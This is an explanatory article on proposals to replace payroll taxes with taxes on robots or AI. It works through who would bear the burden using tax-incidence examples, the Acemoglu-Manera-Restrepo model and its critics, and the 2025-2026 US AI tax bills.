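# Replacing payroll taxes with a tax on robots or AI: who would bear the burden

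## Payroll taxes, AI taxes and who really pays a tax

A robot tax, or AI tax, is a tax on machines or software that do work people would otherwise do. A payroll tax is a tax on wages, owed by the employer, the worker or both, and it usually funds social insurance such as public pensions. One idea in the debate over AI and jobs is to tax AI and use the money to cut payroll taxes. If all the revenue from the AI tax goes into the cut, the swap is revenue-neutral, meaning the government collects as much as before.

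Replacing payroll taxes with a tax on AI would make people cheaper to employ and AI more expensive to use, which could help workers. But companies that sell or use AI may raise their prices to recover the tax, and most of the consumers who would pay those higher prices are workers. How much of the payroll tax cut workers would keep therefore depends on prices as well as wages.

### Payroll taxes in the United States and Germany

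The main American payroll taxes fund Social Security, the public pension, and Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. In 2026 the employer and the worker each owe 6.2% of wages for Social Security, up to a ceiling of $184,500 a year, and 1.45% for Medicare, with no ceiling. The combined rate is 15.3% on wages up to the ceiling. A single worker owes a further 0.9% on pay above $200,000, and employers also owe unemployment insurance taxes that vary by state.

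On a $60,000 salary, the employer and the worker each owe $4,590 in payroll taxes. The employer spends $64,590 and the worker has $55,410 left before income tax, a gap of $9,180. A single person with that salary and no other income owes about $5,000 in federal income tax. For people on ordinary wages, payroll taxes are often a larger burden than federal income tax.

German rates are far higher. In 2026 contributions come to about 42% of gross pay, split roughly equally between employer and worker: 18.6% for pensions, 14.6% for health insurance plus a supplement averaging around 2.9%, 2.6% for unemployment insurance and 3.6% for long-term care. Workers without children owe a little more for care. On a salary of €50,000, each side owes about €10,600. Pension contributions apply only to the first €101,400 of annual pay, and health contributions only to the first €69,750.

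Governments depend heavily on taxing work. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the research organisation RAND, puts taxes on labour at about two-thirds of US federal revenue. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, puts them at about three-quarters, counting both income and payroll taxes. The RAND brief estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers hit hardest. According to Wenger, the loss to the federal budget would depend on whether displaced workers found new jobs and whether firms charged monopoly prices for AI.

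### Who owes a tax and who bears it

Legal liability for a tax is the duty to send the money to the government. Incidence refers to who ends up poorer because of the tax. These are often different people, because whoever owes the tax can try to recover it by changing a price or a wage.

In a hypothetical market for AI-translated documents, many sellers compete, the price is $5 a document, and customers buy 150 a day. Customers buy 10 fewer for every dollar the price rises, and sellers offer 30 fewer for every dollar less they keep per document. The government then taxes sellers $1 per document. If sellers absorbed the whole dollar, they would offer only 120 documents while customers still wanted 150, and the shortage would push the price up. The price settles at $5.75, where customers buy an average of 142.5 documents a day and sellers, who keep $4.75 after tax, offer the same number. Customers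 therefore bear 75 cents of the tax, although sellers owe the full dollar.

Economists call the rise in price per dollar of tax the price pass-through, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). Here ρ is 0.75. In a competitive market and for a small tax,

ρ = e_S / (e_S + e_D),

where e_S is the percentage by which sellers change the amount they offer when the price changes by 1%, and e_D is the matching percentage for buyers, taken as a positive number. In the translation market e_S is 1 and e_D is one-third. Whichever side can more easily walk away bears less of the tax. If sellers can expand or shrink at a constant cost per document, ρ is 1 and customers bear everything. If the number of documents on offer cannot change at all, ρ is 0.

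Making customers liable for the tax instead would change nothing in this market. They would pay sellers $4.75 and send $1 to the government, so they would still spend $5.75 in total. Yet much of the political argument for AI taxes rests on who owes them. The Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, wants AI providers, not consumers, to owe the tax. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements for a Senate bill, the technologist Jason Goldman praises the plan because the industry pays for it, "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone." Neither statement establishes who would bear the tax. Gabriel Weinberg is more candid about this in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. He founded the search company DuckDuckGo, which buys AI from others, and says it would be willing "ultimately" to pay a tax that the leading AI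 companies would presumably collect.

The same reasoning applies to wages. An employer whose payroll tax falls by a dollar can raise pay, cut prices or keep the money as profit. In a competitive labour market, it should not matter in the long run how the law splits the tax between employer and worker, and workers should receive most of a cut if they would work about the same hours whatever the pay. The split does matter in the short run, because a cut in the worker's half appears in the next payslip, while a cut in the employer's half reaches workers only when wages rise. AI also may not be a market of many small sellers, and a seller with market power does not follow the pricing rule above.

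### What an AI tax can tax

Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI, grouped by what is taxed and who would owe the tax. To work out who bears the burden, it helps to distinguish between taxes on the machines, taxes on what they produce, and taxes on an employer's decision to replace a worker with a machine.

Taxes on the stock of machines or computing power include charges on AI chips and data centres, and the removal of tax breaks that let a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. A compute tax, which can fall on the chips, data centres or processing time behind AI, belongs partly in this group. A tax of this kind on new equipment raises the cost of building capacity but not the cost of running existing chips, so it may raise prices slowly, as companies build less.

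The amount owed under a tax on AI use or sales rises with each transaction. The best known of these taxes is the token tax. A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one, that an AI model reads or writes. AI companies already count tokens to bill their large customers. A token tax can be a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. If prices fall quickly, only the percentage tax falls with them. A revenue tax applies a percentage to everything a company earns from selling AI. Both token and revenue taxes add to the cost of the next sale, which gives the seller an immediate reason to raise the price.

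An employer owes an automation tax when it moves a task from a worker to a machine. Zak Kidd, founder of the technology firm AskHumans, has pitched a version to state governors. Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*, reports Kidd's example of a hotel that replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a $2-an-hour robot. American payroll taxes on $28 come to about $4.28. If the hotel owed that much for each hour of robot work, the robot would cost $6.28 an hour, still less than a quarter of the housekeeper's wage. The tax would recover the lost revenue but hardly change the hotel's decision.

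Each kind of tax is hard to define in its own way. Electricity is easy to meter, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, but it is much harder to tell which electricity was used for AI. Lawmakers must also choose whether the developer, the company deploying the model or the owner of the data centre owes the tax. An automation tax requires someone to decide whether a machine replaced a particular worker, but a new firm that uses AI from the start and never hires anyone has no replaced workers to count.

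### The proposals of 2025 and 2026, and where their money would go

The most detailed token tax before Congress is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Casar introduced in the House in August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Large AI companies would owe the higher of two amounts. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, gives the starting rates as 2% of the market value of the tokens a company processes and 3% of what it earns from AI services and certain dealings with related companies. A company that processed $1 billion worth of tokens and earned $800 million would owe $24 million, because the token charge would be only $20 million. At these rates, the token charge is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be for a company that gives much of its AI away.

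Rep. Greg Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the double base is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The starting rates apply while U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5%, and they rise when it is higher. The bill also works partly as an automation tax. According to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

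All the receipts would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. Casar argues in his op-ed that replacing a worker with AI now works as a tax break because the company saves payroll tax, but the bill would tax the AI and leave the payroll tax unchanged.

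Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has followed a similar path. His 2025 roadmap proposed an "AI Horizon Fund". *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership* lists possible ways to pay for it, including charges on large-scale use of power, water and land, on profits from AI-powered advertising tools and on AI windfalls. The bill that followed in September 2026 would fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits through new AI and digital advertising taxes on the largest technology companies, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026).

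Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, endorsed taxes on both AI tokens and robots in August 2026, nearly a decade after he first proposed a robot tax. He objects that an employer owes payroll tax on a person's earnings but can usually deduct the cost of a robot right away. This is a natural argument for replacing payroll taxes with a robot tax, but Gates would spend the revenue on retraining and a stronger safety net (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*).

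Weinberg suggests a 10% surcharge on token charges. The money would stay in a legally protected fund for displaced workers until it is clearer who they are and what they need. Weinberg chose 10% to roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes. The employer's share for Social Security and Medicare is 7.65%, so the surcharge rate would be somewhat higher, though it would apply to a different base.

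Other plans differ more in what they tax than in what they do with the proceeds:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, with the money "redistributed in some way," as Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports.
- Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data centres, with priority for people whom AI harms economically. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour and expects $1.76 billion a year for uses such as affordable housing and public lands. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes both.
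- Senator Bernie Sanders would take a one-time tax in company stock from large AI firms. The resulting public fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support education, health care and housing, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.
- The writer Scott Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, favours an automation tax that companies could avoid by sharing their gains from AI, for instance through a four-day week at full pay or through lower prices.

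Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, comes closest to proposing a swap. In a television interview in March 2026, he said that "we should actually try to stop taxing labor" and tax AI instead. Angelo's article gives no rate or detailed plan, and discusses the idea mainly as a replacement for income tax. It also mentions Senator Cory Booker's bill to end income tax on the first $75,000 of earnings and the investor Vinod Khosla's call to end it for people making under $100,000. There are plans to tax AI and plans to tax work less, but hardly anyone has combined the two and specified rates.

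A payroll tax cut goes to people who still have work and to their employers, while a jobs programme or a retraining grant goes to people who have lost work. Someone who has lost a job to AI gets nothing from the cut and still faces any rise in prices.

### What workers gain from each dollar swapped

Suppose a government collects one more dollar from an AI tax and one less from payroll taxes. Workers receive a share φ (phi) of the payroll tax cut as higher take-home pay. Employers receive the rest, 1 − φ, and pass on ρP of each dollar they receive to their customers through lower prices. Workers get only part of that benefit, because retired people, investors and others buy things too. If s is the share of a price change that falls on workers' purchases, lower prices are worth s·ρP·(1 − φ) to workers.

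On the other side, the AI tax raises prices by ρA per dollar, which costs workers s·ρA. The tax may also lead companies to invest less in equipment that makes workers more productive, and wages would then suffer. Robert Seamans of New York University raised this objection to robot taxes in 2017, as Pringle recounts. Call any such loss ω (omega). Workers' gain per dollar swapped is then

φ + s·ρP·(1 − φ) − s·ρA − ω.

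| Term | Meaning | Value in the example | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of the payroll tax cut that reaches take-home pay | 0.6 | How far do wages rise when payroll taxes fall? |
| ρP | Price cut per dollar of the payroll tax cut that employers receive | 1 | Did prices fall after earlier swaps that cut payroll taxes? |
| ρA | Price rise per dollar of AI tax | 0 or 1 | How do sellers price AI-performed work, and how have they responded to taxes on digital services? |
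| s | Share of price changes that falls on workers' purchases | 0.6 | Who buys the goods and services whose prices change? |
| ω | Wage loss per dollar from reduced investment | 0 | Does taxing machines lower wages? |

With the values in the table, workers receive 60 cents in pay. Employers receive the other 40 cents and pass all of it on through lower prices, which gives workers another 24 cents. Workers therefore gain 84 cents before counting the AI tax. If AI sellers cannot raise their prices at all, workers keep the full 84 cents. If sellers pass on the whole tax, workers lose 60 cents to higher prices and keep 24. With the pass-through of 0.75 from the translation market, they would keep 39 cents.

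The result is sensitive to these illustrative values. If employers keep their 40 cents as profit, so that ρP is 0, while AI sellers pass on the whole tax, workers gain 60 cents in pay and lose 60 cents through higher prices, so they break even. If employers instead pass on their whole saving and AI sellers still pass on the whole tax, ρP and ρA both equal 1 and the formula simplifies to φ(1 − s) − ω. Workers then come out ahead because they alone get the wage gain, while other consumers share the higher prices. If none of the tax cut reached wages, workers would gain nothing, even though every employer had cut its prices.

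The formula adds up the direct effects of a small swap and ignores most changes in behaviour. Companies might hire more people once labour is cheaper. They might also buy less AI, and the tax would then raise less and pay for a smaller payroll tax cut. The formula uses the same value of s for both price changes, although a payroll tax cut should lower prices most where labour is a large part of the cost, such as in home care, and an AI tax would raise prices where AI does much of the work. It gives no weight to profits, even though some workers own shares through their pension funds. It also gives only the gain per dollar, so the total gain depends on how much an AI tax could raise.

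## The case for the swap: taxes favour machines over workers

Supporters of the swap argue that a company choosing between a person and a machine for a task compares their costs after tax. If taxes are heavier on labour than on machinery, the machine can be cheaper even when it does the job no better and uses more resources.

Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, give the example of a robot that costs a firm $50,000 to buy and run, and a worker who costs $45,000 over the same period and produces the same output. Without taxes, the firm would employ the worker. If tax benefits for the robot alone cut its cost to $40,000, the firm automates and saves $5,000. Society then uses $50,000 worth of equipment and power for output that $45,000 worth of work would have produced.

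High labour taxes can have the same effect even if robots get no special treatment. Suppose a worker would do a task for $30,000 in take-home pay, and taxes take 25.5% of what the employer spends, so the employer must spend about $40,300. A machine for the same task costs $36,000 a year, of which $6,000 is the return that investors require. A 5% tax on that return adds $300. The firm chooses the machine, although without taxes the worker would cost $6,000 less. A swap would cut the tax on the worker and raise the tax on the machine. With a labour tax of 20% and an extra $1,500 tax on the machine, the worker would cost $37,500 and the machine $37,800, so the firm would keep the worker.

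The legal scholars Abbott and Bogenschneider argue that the tax system should at least be neutral between robots and people. They suggest withdrawing some deductions from heavily automated firms, giving tax preferences to firms that employ people, and charging an automation tax when machines cause layoffs. The automation tax would copy American unemployment insurance, in which employers that lay off more people pay higher rates. They warn that firms might bring layoffs forward to beat the start date. South Korea's "robot tax" of 2017 was a mild version of their proposal to withdraw deductions. Korean companies could deduct 3 to 7 percent of the cost of automation equipment from their taxes, and the government planned to lower that rate by up to two percentage points.

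### The size of the tax gap

Supporters and critics both cite the estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which puts the effective tax on labour at 25.5%. This is the share of an employer's spending on a worker that the worker does not receive. It combines the 15.3% payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10%, the rate for people outside the top 5% of earners. It also adjusts for benefits such as health insurance, because workers value a dollar of employer spending on benefits at only about 65 cents. The effective tax rises to 33.5% if it includes the welfare and disability payments that people lose when they find work.

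For capital, the effective tax is the gap between the return a firm must earn on an investment and the return its investors keep:

1 / (1 − tax rate) = firm's return / investors' return after tax.

If a machine has to earn 5% for investors to keep 4%, the effective tax rate is 20%. That was roughly the rate on software and equipment in 2000. It fell to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

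About half of the decline came from faster write-offs. Companies traditionally deduct the cost of a machine from taxable profit over several years, but the 2017 reform let them deduct the full cost of most equipment and software in the year of purchase. This provision had begun to phase out when Congress made it permanent in 2025, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The center therefore treats 25.5% and 5% as today's rates and applies the argument to AI.

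The 5% figure applies to equipment and software that a business invests in. A firm that rents AI by the token deducts the bill as an ordinary expense, as it does wages. The write-off goes to the data centre's owner, and it affects the renting firm's choice between AI and workers only if it lowers the price of AI.

### Why a tax gap can cause too much automation

Acemoglu and colleagues model production as a list of tasks, ordered from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people. Firms use machines for every task up to the point where a person becomes cheaper. Automating the tasks near that point saves almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation", because it displaces workers while barely raising productivity. Leaving a few of these tasks to people would reduce the economy's output very little.

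The benefit of the swap depends on whether too few people already have work. High labour taxes might be one reason for this. In the model, employers also pay more than the least that workers would accept, perhaps because workers bargain or because better pay motivates them, and so they hire too few people. Acemoglu and colleagues set this gap at 15% of the wage, based on studies of how much people's earnings fall permanently after they lose a job, which mostly find losses of 5 to 25%.

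They then look for the tax rates that raise a given amount of revenue at the least cost to households. With τ_K as the tax on capital and τ_L as the tax on labour, the answer is

τ_K / (1 − τ_K) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / ε_K)

τ_L / (1 − τ_L) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / ε_L) − g / (1 + μ).

Here ε_K and ε_L are the percentages by which people supply more capital or labour when they keep 1% more of what it earns, g is the labour market gap, and μ measures how much more a dollar is worth to society as public revenue than in private hands. Under the formulas, the best tax rate is lower for whichever responds more strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues set ε_K at 0.65 and ε_L at 0.7, so without the labour market gap the two rates would be almost the same. With the gap, the best rates are 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital.

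The table compares several reforms with the tax system of the 2010s, before the 2017 reform widened the difference between the two rates. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers.

| Tax system | Labour tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Change in employment | Change in labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s system | 25.5% | 10% | none | – | – |
| Optimal rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | none | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
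| Automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Automation tax and lower labour tax | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +2.54 points |

Moving to the optimal rates is a revenue-neutral swap. The labour tax falls by 7.3 points, close to the employer's half of the American payroll tax, and a higher tax on capital in general, a much broader base than AI, makes up the lost revenue. No automation tax is needed in this case, because firms that face the right prices for labour and capital make the right decisions about automation.

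An automation tax helps only when the government cannot set the other rates properly. At 10.15%, it would stop a firm from automating a task unless the machine cut the cost by more than 10.15%. Output would fall by 0.1%. The tax would raise no money directly, because it applies only to tasks that firms would then leave to people, but revenue would still rise by 1.41% because more people would be working and paying tax. In the last row of the table, the extra revenue pays for a labour tax cut of only 0.6 percentage points. An automation tax that stops only wasteful automation is therefore a poor way to fund a large payroll tax cut.

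### The same money spent on two different tax cuts

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare the capital tax cuts made after 2000 with cutting labour taxes instead. They estimate that reducing the effective tax on capital from 20% to 10% cost 10.49% of government revenue and raised employment by 1.01%, at $162,851 per additional job. For the same cost, the government could have lowered the labour tax from 25.5% to 21.09%, for example by cutting payroll taxes, and raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per additional job.

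Part of the difference arises because cheaper capital encourages firms to automate, while cheaper labour discourages it. The capital tax cut raised the capital stock by 5.64%, compared with 1.14% for the labour tax cut, but the labour tax cut raised output more, by 2.83% against 2.38%. A third option, cutting the capital tax to 8.58% and adding an automation tax of 11.42%, would have raised employment by 2.43% at $67,316 per job.

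These results support a payroll tax cut more directly than a tax on AI. Moving to the optimal rates raises employment by 4%, but the gain to households is worth only 0.38% of their consumption. The model has a single representative household that both works and owns the capital, so it cannot show how workers and investors would share the gain. Its goods markets are competitive, which rules out an AI company with the market power to set prices.

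Other changes to the model strengthen the case. If lower labour taxes also encourage people to invest in skills, the best labour tax falls to 16.9% and the gain in employment rises to 5.73%. If developers can choose what kind of technology to invent, years of favourable tax treatment for machines may have drawn research away from tools that create new work for people. In that case the government might have reason to discourage automation research for a time, even after correcting the tax rates.

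### Is an immediate write-off a tax break?

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, the tax analyst Adam Michel rejects the claim that the tax code favours machines. He points out that companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, so deducting a machine in the year they buy it treats the two equally and is not a subsidy. He thinks the 5% estimate is largely a result of timing, because a company that takes its deductions early has fewer left for later years.

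A company gains somewhat more by deducting the cost of a machine immediately than by spreading the deduction over several years. At a 21% corporate tax rate, deducting a $100,000 machine at once saves $21,000 in tax immediately. If the company spreads the deduction over seven equal annual instalments, starting now, the savings are worth about $18,200 today at an interest rate of 5%. The immediate write-off is worth about $2,800 more, and this advantage shrinks as interest rates fall.

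Michel is right that full write-off removes the corporate tax from the choice between a worker and a machine. Every dollar a company spends on either reduces its taxable profit by a dollar in the same year. But Acemoglu and colleagues do account for timing, by converting future deductions into today's money before calculating the effective tax. With a full write-off, the government in effect pays 21% of the machine's cost and later collects 21% of what it earns. For an investment that just breaks even, the two amounts cancel out.

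The remaining tax is the one investors owe on their own returns. It is low on average, partly because American households held only about 37% of corporate shares directly in 2018, and the authors assume that funds and tax-favoured accounts held the rest without further tax. If the company borrows to buy the machine, it can deduct the interest as well as the full purchase price, and the effective tax can fall below zero, which equal treatment of wages and machines does not explain.

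Eric Zwick, an economist who discussed the paper at the 2020 Brookings conference, shared part of Michel's concern. The estimates rely on corporate tax receipts as a share of profits, and Zwick worried that receipts drop at first when companies take early write-offs, then recover later. He also noted that congressional estimators had put the cost of the 2017 write-offs at less than a tenth of the cost of the corporate rate cut. Still, he thought it fairly uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital had fallen over time.

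Michel also cites a much higher tax rate on capital. The top federal rate on corporate profits is roughly 40% once shareholders' taxes are included, similar to the top rate on wages, and he concludes that capital and labour bear roughly equal burdens overall. But the top rate matters most for investments that earn large profits. A firm that replaces a worker with a slightly cheaper machine earns hardly any profit by doing so, so the lower rate is a better guide to that decision. The higher rate is more relevant to a highly profitable AI company.

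The payroll tax is the only important difference Michel accepts between the taxation of workers and machines. He plays it down because economists generally expect workers to bear the tax through lower pay, which would leave the employer's costs unchanged. If so, a payroll tax cut would mainly raise take-home pay and do little to slow automation.

### Doubts about the size of the effects

Other objections at Brookings concerned how readily people supply capital. Zwick called the assumed elasticity of 0.65 nonstandard and pointed to estimates of between 6 and 14. Robert Hall said that if the supply of capital were perfectly responsive, the best capital tax would be around 10%, about the actual rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the higher figures measure how firms respond, when what matters is how much households save. He put the best estimates near 0.7 but agreed that they were uncertain.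 The paper's conclusion that labour taxes are too high still holds at an elasticity of 1, but not at every value the critics proposed.

The commentators also questioned the assumption that capital markets work better than labour markets. The authors tested this by giving capital a 15% gap of its own, which cut the gains by about half.

Lawrence Katz doubted that tax officials could identify so-so automation. He argued that driverless trucks might displace drivers for little benefit at first, but later make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and jobs appear. He also expected companies to relabel their equipment to avoid the tax. Zwick noted that consultants already help companies reclassify parts of buildings as equipment for write-offs. Acemoglu conceded that how to implement an automation tax needed more thought. If it proved unworkable, he said, the government could still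 reduce the favourable treatment of capital and cut payroll taxes.

### Firms that lay off one another's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers an argument for taxing automation that would apply even if existing taxes were neutral. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the industry.

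In an example that fits the paper's illustrative values, seven competing firms each have jobs that pay $50,000 and that AI could do for $15,000. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff reduces the industry's sales by $17,500. The firm responsible loses only $2,500 of this, and its six rivals lose the other $15,000.

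The firm therefore gains $32,500, the $35,000 it saves on the job minus $2,500 in lost sales. The gain to all seven firms together is only $17,500. Each further task is harder to automate, so the firm continues until the next one would cost $32,500 to integrate. If the firms acted together, they would stop at $17,500. Competition leads them to automate nearly twice as much as would maximise their combined profit, which leaves both the firms and their workers worse off. Agreeing to automate less would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking the agreement.

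A tax per automated job can correct this by charging the firm for the sales its rivals lose:

tax per job = lost sales × (1 − 1/N),

where N is the number of firms. In the example, the tax is $15,000. A tax on profits has no such effect. If the government takes 20% of a firm's profit, the firm keeps 80% whatever it decides, so the choice that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it. A universal basic income does not alter the decision either, because it adds the same amount to spending however many workers a firm replaces.

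Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would use the revenue from an automation tax to retrain or support displaced workers. The more income those workers recovered, the lower the tax would need to be. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the tax in the model would become a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not include a payroll tax cut among the six policies they compare, but cutting the employer's share could work like the automation tax by reducing what a firm saves when it replaces a worker.

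The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. In the basic model, the owners of firms spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend some of their profits there, the problem shrinks but usually remains. More importantly for the swap, the industry's output is fixed and the price depends only on how much customers spend. Firms therefore cannot raise prices to recover the tax, so the model leaves out any burden that consumers might bear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced workers on the scale their argument requires, and that a tax in one country could push the use of AI abroad.

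### When a robot or AI tax is worth having

Other economists have asked whether a robot tax could reduce inequality. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with enough different taxes should not tax intermediate inputs, the things businesses buy to produce something else, which include robots. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) explains why the rule can fail. Its model has routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. In the model, the government can see how much people earn but not which kind of worker they are.

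The government can help routine workers through the income tax only up to a point. If it is too generous to people on routine workers' incomes, non-routine workers can cut their hours, earn the same amount and get the same tax treatment. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, so non-routine workers gain less from doing this. The government can then redistribute more, though the economy produces somewhat less.

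In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade beginning in 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. The model assumes that people already in the labour force cannot change occupation. Young people can choose to acquire non-routine skills, but they would have less reason to do so if support for routine workers were generous. Bill Gates has argued that a tax on robots should replace the revenue lost when jobs disappear. Rebelo and colleagues do not rely on that argument, because automation increases total tax revenue in their model.

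AI may reverse the inequality between cognitive and manual workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that AI lowers cognitive workers' wages relative to manual workers' wages. While cognitive workers are still better off, AI narrows the gap, and the best policy in the model is to subsidise it. Once their relative pay has fallen so far that they consider switching to manual jobs, the government should tax AI and subsidise manual labour. Paying everyone a basic income would not change either conclusion. Growiec and colleagues do not estimate when that point will come or what the tax rate should be, but they think rapid progress in AI could bring it soon.

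## The case against: the burden returns to workers

Critics of AI taxes argue that workers would lose what they gained from a payroll tax cut through higher prices or lower wages. Businesses use AI to produce other things, so taxing it would raise costs across the economy. Investors in data centres could put their money elsewhere if the tax reduced their returns, so wages would fall instead. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) sets out most of this case. Michel and analysts at the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, make similar arguments.

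### How an input tax spreads

Drug companies, weather services, banks and logistics firms all buy computing power, and Albrecht expects each to pass on the cost of a compute tax. Michel calls the result a hidden tax on final products, because its size depends on how many production stages a product goes through. Gordon and Patel share this concern in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, although they favour heavier taxes on income from capital.

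If the government taxes a single input once, firms can pass the tax on without increasing it, and it becomes a smaller part of the price at each stage. Suppose an AI developer sells $100 worth of tokens to a software company and adds a 10% tax. The software company has $50 of other costs, so it charges $160 instead of $150. The tax is still $10, which is less than 7% of the product's original price. Albrecht compares a compute tax to a tariff on car parts, which he says can turn from 10% into 30% on the finished car, but he does not show the calculation.

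The total does grow if the government taxes several stages. If the software company's product also counts as AI, the company owes another $16, which is 10% of $160. Its customer then pays $176, including $26 in tax from the two stages. A company that did both jobs itself would owe only $15. A revenue tax on AI services could therefore favour large developers over the smaller firms that build on their models.

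Percentage markups have a similar effect. If two firms later in the supply chain each add 20% to their costs, a $10 tax raises the final price by $14.40, so ρA is 1.44. With the other illustrative values used earlier, workers would lose 86 cents per dollar of AI tax and gain 84 cents from the payroll tax cut. But firms that mark up their costs this way should also cut prices by more than a dollar for each dollar of payroll tax they save. If ρP is also 1.44, workers gain a net 8 cents.

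An input tax also changes how firms produce. Suppose a firm can check an invoice with AI for $1.00 or with older software for $1.05. A 10% tax raises the cost of AI to $1.10, so the firm uses the older software. Its customers pay 5 cents more, but the government collects nothing to fund a payroll tax cut.

### The rule against taxing inputs

If the government taxed the finished invoice service by 5 cents instead, customers would pay the same $1.05, the firm would keep using AI, and the government would have 5 cents to spend. This is the intuition behind Diamond and Mirrlees's result in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*. When firms make no pure profit, a tax on their inputs must be reflected in the prices of final goods. The government could raise the money by taxing those goods directly, without pushing firms to use a costlier method.

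Their general argument starts from an economy that produces less than it could. The government could then change a price slightly to make someone better off and no one worse off, and the economy could still produce what people wanted to buy. The original taxes therefore were not the best available.

The rule holds even when the government taxes wages. A payroll tax makes workers more expensive, but it also raises the cost of machines, because other workers build them. A payroll tax cut would therefore lower the cost of both the worker and the $36,000 machine in the earlier example, so it would change the firm's choice by less than that example suggests.

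Diamond and Mirrlees assume that firms compete and take prices as given. They also assume that firms earn no pure profit, or that the government takes all of it, and that the government can tax each kind of final good and labour at any rate it chooses. They note that the rule can fail if private owners keep pure profits or if the government cannot use some of these taxes. The leading AI companies may earn such profits, and the United States has no general national consumption tax.

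Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, study a government with limited ways to redistribute income. They find a case for taxing robots, though the best rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. IndustryWeek's *Should We Tax Robots?* reports that their best rate ranges from 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Weinberg's proposed surcharge is much higher, at 10%, but it would apply to tokens rather than robots.

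Diamond and Mirrlees's rule allows the government to tax what consumers buy. A token tax on household subscriptions could satisfy it if businesses were exempt. Albrecht replies that this would be an ordinary sales tax on AI services for consumers. It would also not apply to the AI work that businesses buy in place of an employee's work.

### How a tax on capital can lower wages

Data centres and chips are capital. Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that savers invest only if their return after tax reaches a certain level, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they invest abroad or spend the money instead. Capital then becomes scarcer until firms pay enough for it to restore the savers' return.

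Suppose that for every $100 of output, workers receive $60 and owners of capital $40, and firms cannot raise their prices. A 1% tax on capital income collects 40 cents. Investors insist on keeping their full $40, so capital now costs firms 40 cents more, and wages have to fall by 40 cents for the firms to break even. In general, for a small tax,

percentage fall in wages = (capital's share / labour's share) × percentage rise in the cost of capital.

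Workers lose as much as the government collects (ω = 1 in the formula for workers' gain), so a payroll tax cut of the same size only brings them back to where they started.

With a larger tax, workers lose more than the government collects. If the tax is already 10%, they lose about $1.09 for each further dollar of revenue when firms find it hard to replace workers with machines (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5), and about $1.33 when firms find it easy (σ = 1.5). The loss is larger in the second case because firms give up more capital when it becomes more expensive. They reduce capital per worker by σ% when capital becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour.

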